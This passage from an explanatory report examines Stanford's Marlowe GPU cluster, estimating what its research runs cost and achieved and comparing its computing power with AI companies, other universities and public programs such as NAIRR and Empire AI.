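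Of these projects, PSI-32B is the most likely to have been impossible at Stanford before Marlowe, because training it would have taken too long. At 16 bytes per parameter, training needs 512 GB of memory, which just fits into the 640 GB of a single node. But one node would have taken 24 times as long as the actual run, or about two years, and no research group would wait that long for an experiment that may fail.

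The team could also have rented GPUs, but at Crusoe's 2026 prices, the run's 138,240 GPU-hours would have cost between $207,000 and $1.4 million. Marlowe's subsidized price was $34,600, which a professor could afford.

The neuroscientist Andreas Tolias's group trained a model with 2 billion parameters to predict activity in the visual cortex, using recordings from 3 million neurons in 330 mice. It later trained larger models on up to 128 GPUs. In Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, the group calls Marlowe's dedicated computing time "essential" for these long runs.

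Even with enough GPUs, the Tolias group found that loading data remained its main bottleneck, since each training example combines neural activity, video and the animal's behavior. With help from NVIDIA's engineers, the group spent a long time looking for delays in its code before it moved to several nodes. It could then add nodes with little loss of efficiency. The group mainly asks for better documentation on training across many GPUs, which suggests that less experienced groups would struggle to do the same.

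Gordon Wetzstein, one of Marlowe's first testers, told Stanford Report in 2024 that the machine had "made possible something that wasn't just three months ago". Tong Wu, a postdoc in his group, works on models that generate long videos of a place. These models tend not to retain what a scene looked like once the camera turns away, so Wu's team added a memory that stores the scene's three-dimensional layout. According to NVIDIA, Marlowe let the team train much larger models on much more video and shortened each round of training.

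Marlowe probably made most of the other work faster or cheaper rather than newly possible. Its special network matters little to such work. The final training of s1 would have cost less than $70 even at Crusoe's highest price. GaussianVision's 90-fold speedup came from better software. A group that is willing to wait can run thousands of separate experiments on Sherlock's GPUs.

Even jobs that use the network do not always gain much from it. Tengyu Ma's group is teaching language models to split a long chain of reasoning into parts that run at the same time. Stanford reports "1.8x strong scaling" for this work on three nodes. If the comparison is with one node, the job ran 1.8 times as fast on three times the hardware, so it used about two thirds more GPU-hours.

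## How Marlowe compares with the computing of AI companies and other universities

AI companies have far more computing power than universities, a difference that people who work on AI policy call the compute gap. Its size depends on how they measure it. An organization's total number of chips limits how much computing it can do, while its largest training run shows how big a model it can build. Chips per researcher is a better guide to how many experiments each person can try.

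### Where two popular comparisons come from

The comparison of 68 GPUs at Stanford with 350,000 at Meta comes from a Washington Post article, *Silicon Valley Is Pricing Academics Out of AI Research* (Nix, Zakrzewski and De Vynck, 2024). According to the full text, which ITPro Today republished, the 68 GPUs belonged to a single research group, Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group, and 350,000 was the number Meta aimed to buy.

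In late 2024, after HAI's leaders had briefed congressional staff, Kantrowitz's *Universities, Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research, Fight for Change* reported that Stanford had "approximately 300" GPUs and Microsoft had 1.8 million. Marlowe accounts for 248 of Stanford's 300. The count evidently leaves out most of the 1,000-plus GPUs in Sherlock. It probably covers only recent models, since HAI's executive director, Russell Wald, says in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that even the best-resourced universities typically have only a few hundred "advanced" GPUs. NVIDIA reports 18 million GPU-hours a year for all of Stanford's clusters, enough to keep more than 2,000 GPUs busy day and night.

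Microsoft's 1.8 million was also a target, which Business Insider found in an internal document, according to TipRanks' *Microsoft internally targeting 1.8M GPUs by December, Insider says* (2024). The target covered GPUs in general, but Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) gives it as 1.8 million H100s. That is almost certainly wrong. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft acquired 485,000 GPUs of the H100's generation in 2024, as TechPowerUp reported. By that estimate, Microsoft acquired about 2,000 GPUs for each one in Marlowe, compared with the commonly cited 6,000.

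### Counting chips in 2026

Companies now use many chips that are faster than the H100, so a plain chip count understates their computing power. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, converts these chips into H100-equivalents. In its data on large sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the most computing power, with a projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Chinese data center at 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that site at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies a similar figure of nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

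Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 4,500 Marlowes. When Marlowe ran its first user jobs in October 2024, the largest site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 400 Marlowes. The gap grew more than tenfold in two years while Marlowe stayed the same size. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and no university replaces its supercomputer that often.

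Companies may share a site or use many, so the size of a site doesn't show how much computing one company uses. OpenAI also owns very little of its hardware, so counting only the chips it owns would miss nearly everything it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of its computing that year went to serving customers. The other half, for research and training, equals about 3,500 Marlowes. This is the fairest of these comparisons, because all of Marlowe is available for research.

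### The largest training run

Marlowe's largest known run is the 30-day training of Dan Yamins's PSI-32B. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the run matched the 45 percent MFU of the February test and lasted the full 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), its total was:

192 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.45 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

All 248 GPUs running at the same efficiency for a year would deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true total would probably be lower, since training runs often stop for faults and checkpoints.

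OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Companies rarely publish these totals, so the larger figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, except Grok 4's, which comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Epoch AI rates its estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as imprecise and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

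| Model | Training total (FLOP) | Time on all of Marlowe at 45 percent MFU |
|---|---|---|
| PSI-32B (upper limit) | 2.2 × 10²³ | 23 days |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 33 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 years |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 18 years |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 43 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 144 years |

Marlowe lets faculty work "at scales previously available only to industry", as Stanford HAI writes, but industry reached those scales years earlier. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, were the first models to pass 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*. By December 2025, the largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), while Marlowe would need six years for one.

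Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, but some company has probably done a larger one since. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

But more computing does not guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. One suspected reason is that other companies had found better training methods. Companies find these methods by running many experiments, and OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. A university that does not try to build the largest models is therefore still at a disadvantage in looking for better methods.

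### Chips per researcher

According to Stanford HAI's 2024 brief, academics who have any GPUs typically have one to eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. If Marlowe were divided equally, each group would get about 1.2 GPUs, near the bottom of the academic range.

OpenAI does not publish how many researchers share its computing. As a rough estimate, if 5,000 people shared the half that goes to research, each would have about 170 H100-equivalents. In a Stanford group of five, each person's equal share of Marlowe would be a quarter of a GPU, or about 1/700 as much.

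Averages are misleading here because nobody needs the same number of GPUs every day. The "thousands" in HAI's brief probably describes how many GPUs a company researcher can use at one time. A group with a Medium project on Marlowe can use 128 GPUs for two days, if it waits in the queue and has enough hours left. A company researcher with 2,000 GPUs then has about 16 times as many as the group, instead of 700 times as many. A shared cluster helps most with work that comes in short bursts, and can't help much when everyone wants to run experiments all year.

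### Other university and public systems

Marlowe is smaller than some other academic AI clusters in the United States. According to Stanford HAI's brief, the University of Texas at Austin bought 600 H100s, Harvard bought 384 and Princeton bought 300. Some institutions have expanded further since.

| System | GPUs | Money | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | 248 H100s | $30 million from Stanford | Stanford faculty and their groups |
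| Kempner cluster, Harvard | 1,144 of four kinds | Institute founded with a $500 million gift | Members of the institute, and other Harvard faculty by competition |
| Empire AI Beta, New York | Probably 288 B200s | $40 million, within a program of over $500 million | Researchers at ten New York institutions |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | No single machine | Federal money and company donations | Researchers across the country |

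Harvard's cluster belongs to the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan provided the money, according to Martinez and Mezitis (2023) in *Harvard’s Kempner Institute Expands Academic Computing Cluster, Adds Nearly 400 GPUs*. An expansion due for completion in spring 2026 included 424 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The institute can give one project nearly 400 of them while other work continues on the remaining GPUs, as John (2026) describes in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*. In a month, such a project could do about twice as much arithmetic as the PSI-32B run. Elise Porter, the institute's executive director, said that "most institutions would have to stop all other work for months" to run a project on that scale. Marlowe's batch queue stopped for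 Kay Giesecke's weekend run.

Kempner's community is also smaller than Marlowe's. For the 2024–25 academic year, the Kempner Institute (2024) assigned 70 percent of its computing to its directors, investigators and the associated faculty who had contributed to the cluster. Research and graduate fellows shared another 23 percent. Faculty elsewhere at Harvard can compete for time on the cluster, according to Harvard Gazette's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*. A Stanford professor in an unrelated field can get access to Marlowe by filling out a short form.

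Empire AI pools the resources of ten institutions, including Columbia, Cornell and New York's two public university systems. Its second machine, Beta, came fully online in August 2026, according to the governor's office (*Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026). The only exact GPU count, 288, comes from a commercial website, OwnYourAI, but it is plausible because it would fill exactly four of Beta's 72-GPU racks. Each of Beta's B200 GPUs has about two and a half times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so Beta would be equal to about 720 H100s, or three Marlowes. The governor's office calls Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country, but by this estimate Harvard's H100s and H200s alone are slightly faster, so the ranking depends on how one measures speed.

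Empire AI shares its machines among ten institutions, which takes time. In July 2025, Harrison (2025), in *Alpha + Beta hardware (fall 2025)*, expected its Beta machine that autumn, but it took almost a year longer. Stanford had users on Marlowe within months of installing it. More than 300 projects are already waiting to use Beta. Users have to pay for it, though the universities subsidize the price, according to the minutes of Columbia University's *Shared Research Computing Policy Advisory Committee (SRCPAC) Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). By that meeting, only 12 of Columbia's principal investigators had used Empire AI's first machine.

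NAIRR has the widest reach. The federal government started it as a pilot to give researchers computing and data from many providers, and applicants do not need a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center for NAIRR that appears permanent and that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). NSF also funds ACCESS, which gives US-based researchers, from graduate students upward, free time on national machines. If a project has no peer-reviewed grant, ACCESS reviewers judge its scientific merit themselves, which Marlowe's published criteria do not require.

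In August 2026, NSF added a $100 million program for regional AI computing, starting with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). An equal split would give each hub $10 million. At the Arizona price of $39,400 per H100, that would buy about 250 GPUs, almost exactly as many as Marlowe has, with nothing left for networks, storage or staff.

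### Whether Marlowe widens the gap among universities

Stanford's researchers can use Marlowe for $0.30 per GPU-hour and also apply to NAIRR and ACCESS, while a researcher at a university without a large cluster cannot apply to use Marlowe. Marlowe probably adds to Stanford's advantage by helping it recruit. According to NVIDIA, Stanford's leaders wanted a platform that would "attract and retain top faculty and students", and some of those people would otherwise work elsewhere.

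Other rich universities are buying GPUs for similar reasons. Yale has pledged $150 million over five years for AI. Nisheeth Vishnoi, a computer scientist on its AI task force, said that without such spending Yale would soon become unattractive and "non-competitive", according to Yale Daily News' *Yale’s next AI priorities center on ethics and wider access, says Provost*. The provost, Scott Strobel, disagreed that the aim was to compete with other universities and said the contest was between higher education and industry. Small colleges fall further behind whichever motive drives the spending.

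Marlowe might help outsiders in two ways. If Stanford groups move large jobs onto it, they may leave more time for others on national machines, although nobody has published figures on this. Stanford's researchers also release some of their models and software. People anywhere can use a released model, but they have no say in which models Stanford builds. Marlowe probably narrows the gap between Stanford and industry a little and increases Stanford's lead over poorer universities by more.

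### The case for public computing

Advocates of public computing usually argue that answering important questions about AI requires the largest models, which universities cannot afford to train. They conclude that universities will fall behind unless they share computing or the public pays for it.

Many important questions do not need the largest models. The reasoning model s1, for example, started from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and needed only about seven GPU-hours of final training. Companies also neglect questions with no obvious product. Wald compares university research on AI with the work behind GPS and MRI, which he thinks no investor would have funded because the returns were too distant. Andreas Tolias's models of the mouse visual cortex are a plausible modern example of such research.

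Some questions are about the largest models, such as whether they have dangerous abilities that smaller ones lack. Even for these, researchers may need permission more than GPUs. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who examined their products in good faith, according to the Post article. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. But outsiders cannot study how an ability develops during training unless they train a comparable model themselves or the company shares intermediate versions of its own.

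**Could universities train a model like GPT-4?** Stanford, Harvard, Texas and Princeton had bought or announced 1,532 H100s between them. At 45 percent MFU, these could do as much arithmetic in about a year as GPT-4's training took. The four universities would have had to stop all other work on those machines, find the engineers and data, and find a way to train one model across four distant sites. Wald told Kantrowitz, "All U.S. universities combined could not build a version of ChatGPT right now." His claim was too pessimistic about arithmetic alone, but it is reasonable about what universities could organize.

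Rich universities could afford to train a model like GPT-4 if they wanted one badly enough, but none could keep paying for models at the frontier. Training GPT-4 took the equivalent of about 13 million H100-hours. At Stanford's estimated cost of $2.76 per hour, that would be $36 million, a little more than the university invested in Marlowe. Training Grok 4 would cost about $860 million, or 8 percent of Stanford's yearly budget, not counting experiments or salaries.

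Shared or public computing would address only part of the reason universities have lost their lead in building models. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and universities produced three, according to the Post article. (Kantrowitz quotes Wald as giving industry's number as 22.) This measure favors whoever has the most GPUs, however. More GPUs also would not close the gap in pay between universities and industry. Meta's median pay for AI research scientists was $335,250 in 2023, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs take jobs in industry, compared with 21 percent two decades earlier.

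Public computing at the scale Congress has discussed would still be small compared with industry's. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make NAIRR permanent, might have provided $400 million to $500 million a year for six years, Wald said in 2024. It did not pass in that Congress. The midpoint of that range is $2.7 billion over six years, enough for 90 Marlowes at $30 million each, or about 2 percent of Colossus 2. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Such a program would still make a great difference to researchers who now have one GPU or none, and that is a better argument for it than catching up with OpenAI.

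HAI's leaders now make a version of this argument. In 2023, Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, asked President Biden for a national store of computing and data so that academics could keep up with technology companies. After HAI's merger with Stanford Data Science in 2026, she said that "the goal isn't simply to keep pace with industry". In Stanford Report's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era*, she emphasizes fundamental research and the open datasets and tools that earlier advances in AI depended on. James Landay argues that people cannot judge whether AI systems are safe without knowing what is in them, so universities should publish their code, data and models. Both still want more computing. Landay plans teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers, and Li says serious AI research requires new infrastructure.

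### Depending on companies anyway

Universities that do open research still depend on technology companies. s1 builds on an open model from Alibaba, which could keep its next one private. Microsoft gave NAIRR $20 million in computing credits. Even in 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one author from a technology company. David Harris, a former research manager at Meta, told the Post that companies might not censor results but can influence which projects researchers take on. A critic of Meta might also hesitate to join an institute that Zuckerberg paid for, even if he never interferes.

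In *Stanford's big AI bet*, a February opinion column in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, Gupta (2026) warned that if the AI boom ended, the big cloud companies might withdraw the credits that many researchers use. Utsav Gupta, a master's student who had worked in Silicon Valley, pointed out that Stanford's clusters are small beside those of these companies. He urged Stanford to "build compute that does not depend on corporate charity" and to keep open models that can run locally as a backup. He also suggested moving large training runs to off-peak hours and protecting computing for teaching.

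Gupta's scenario is speculative, as he acknowledged, but it is a good reason to own a machine like Marlowe. If every company ended its credits, Stanford could still run Marlowe and any open models it had already downloaded. Replacing Marlowe after a crash in AI shares would be harder, because Stanford would probably have less money to buy GPUs, although they would probably be cheaper. Endowment payouts covered more than 21 percent of Stanford's operating expenses in the 2024 fiscal year, and by August 2025 over a third of its investments were in private equity, mainly venture capital and growth companies.
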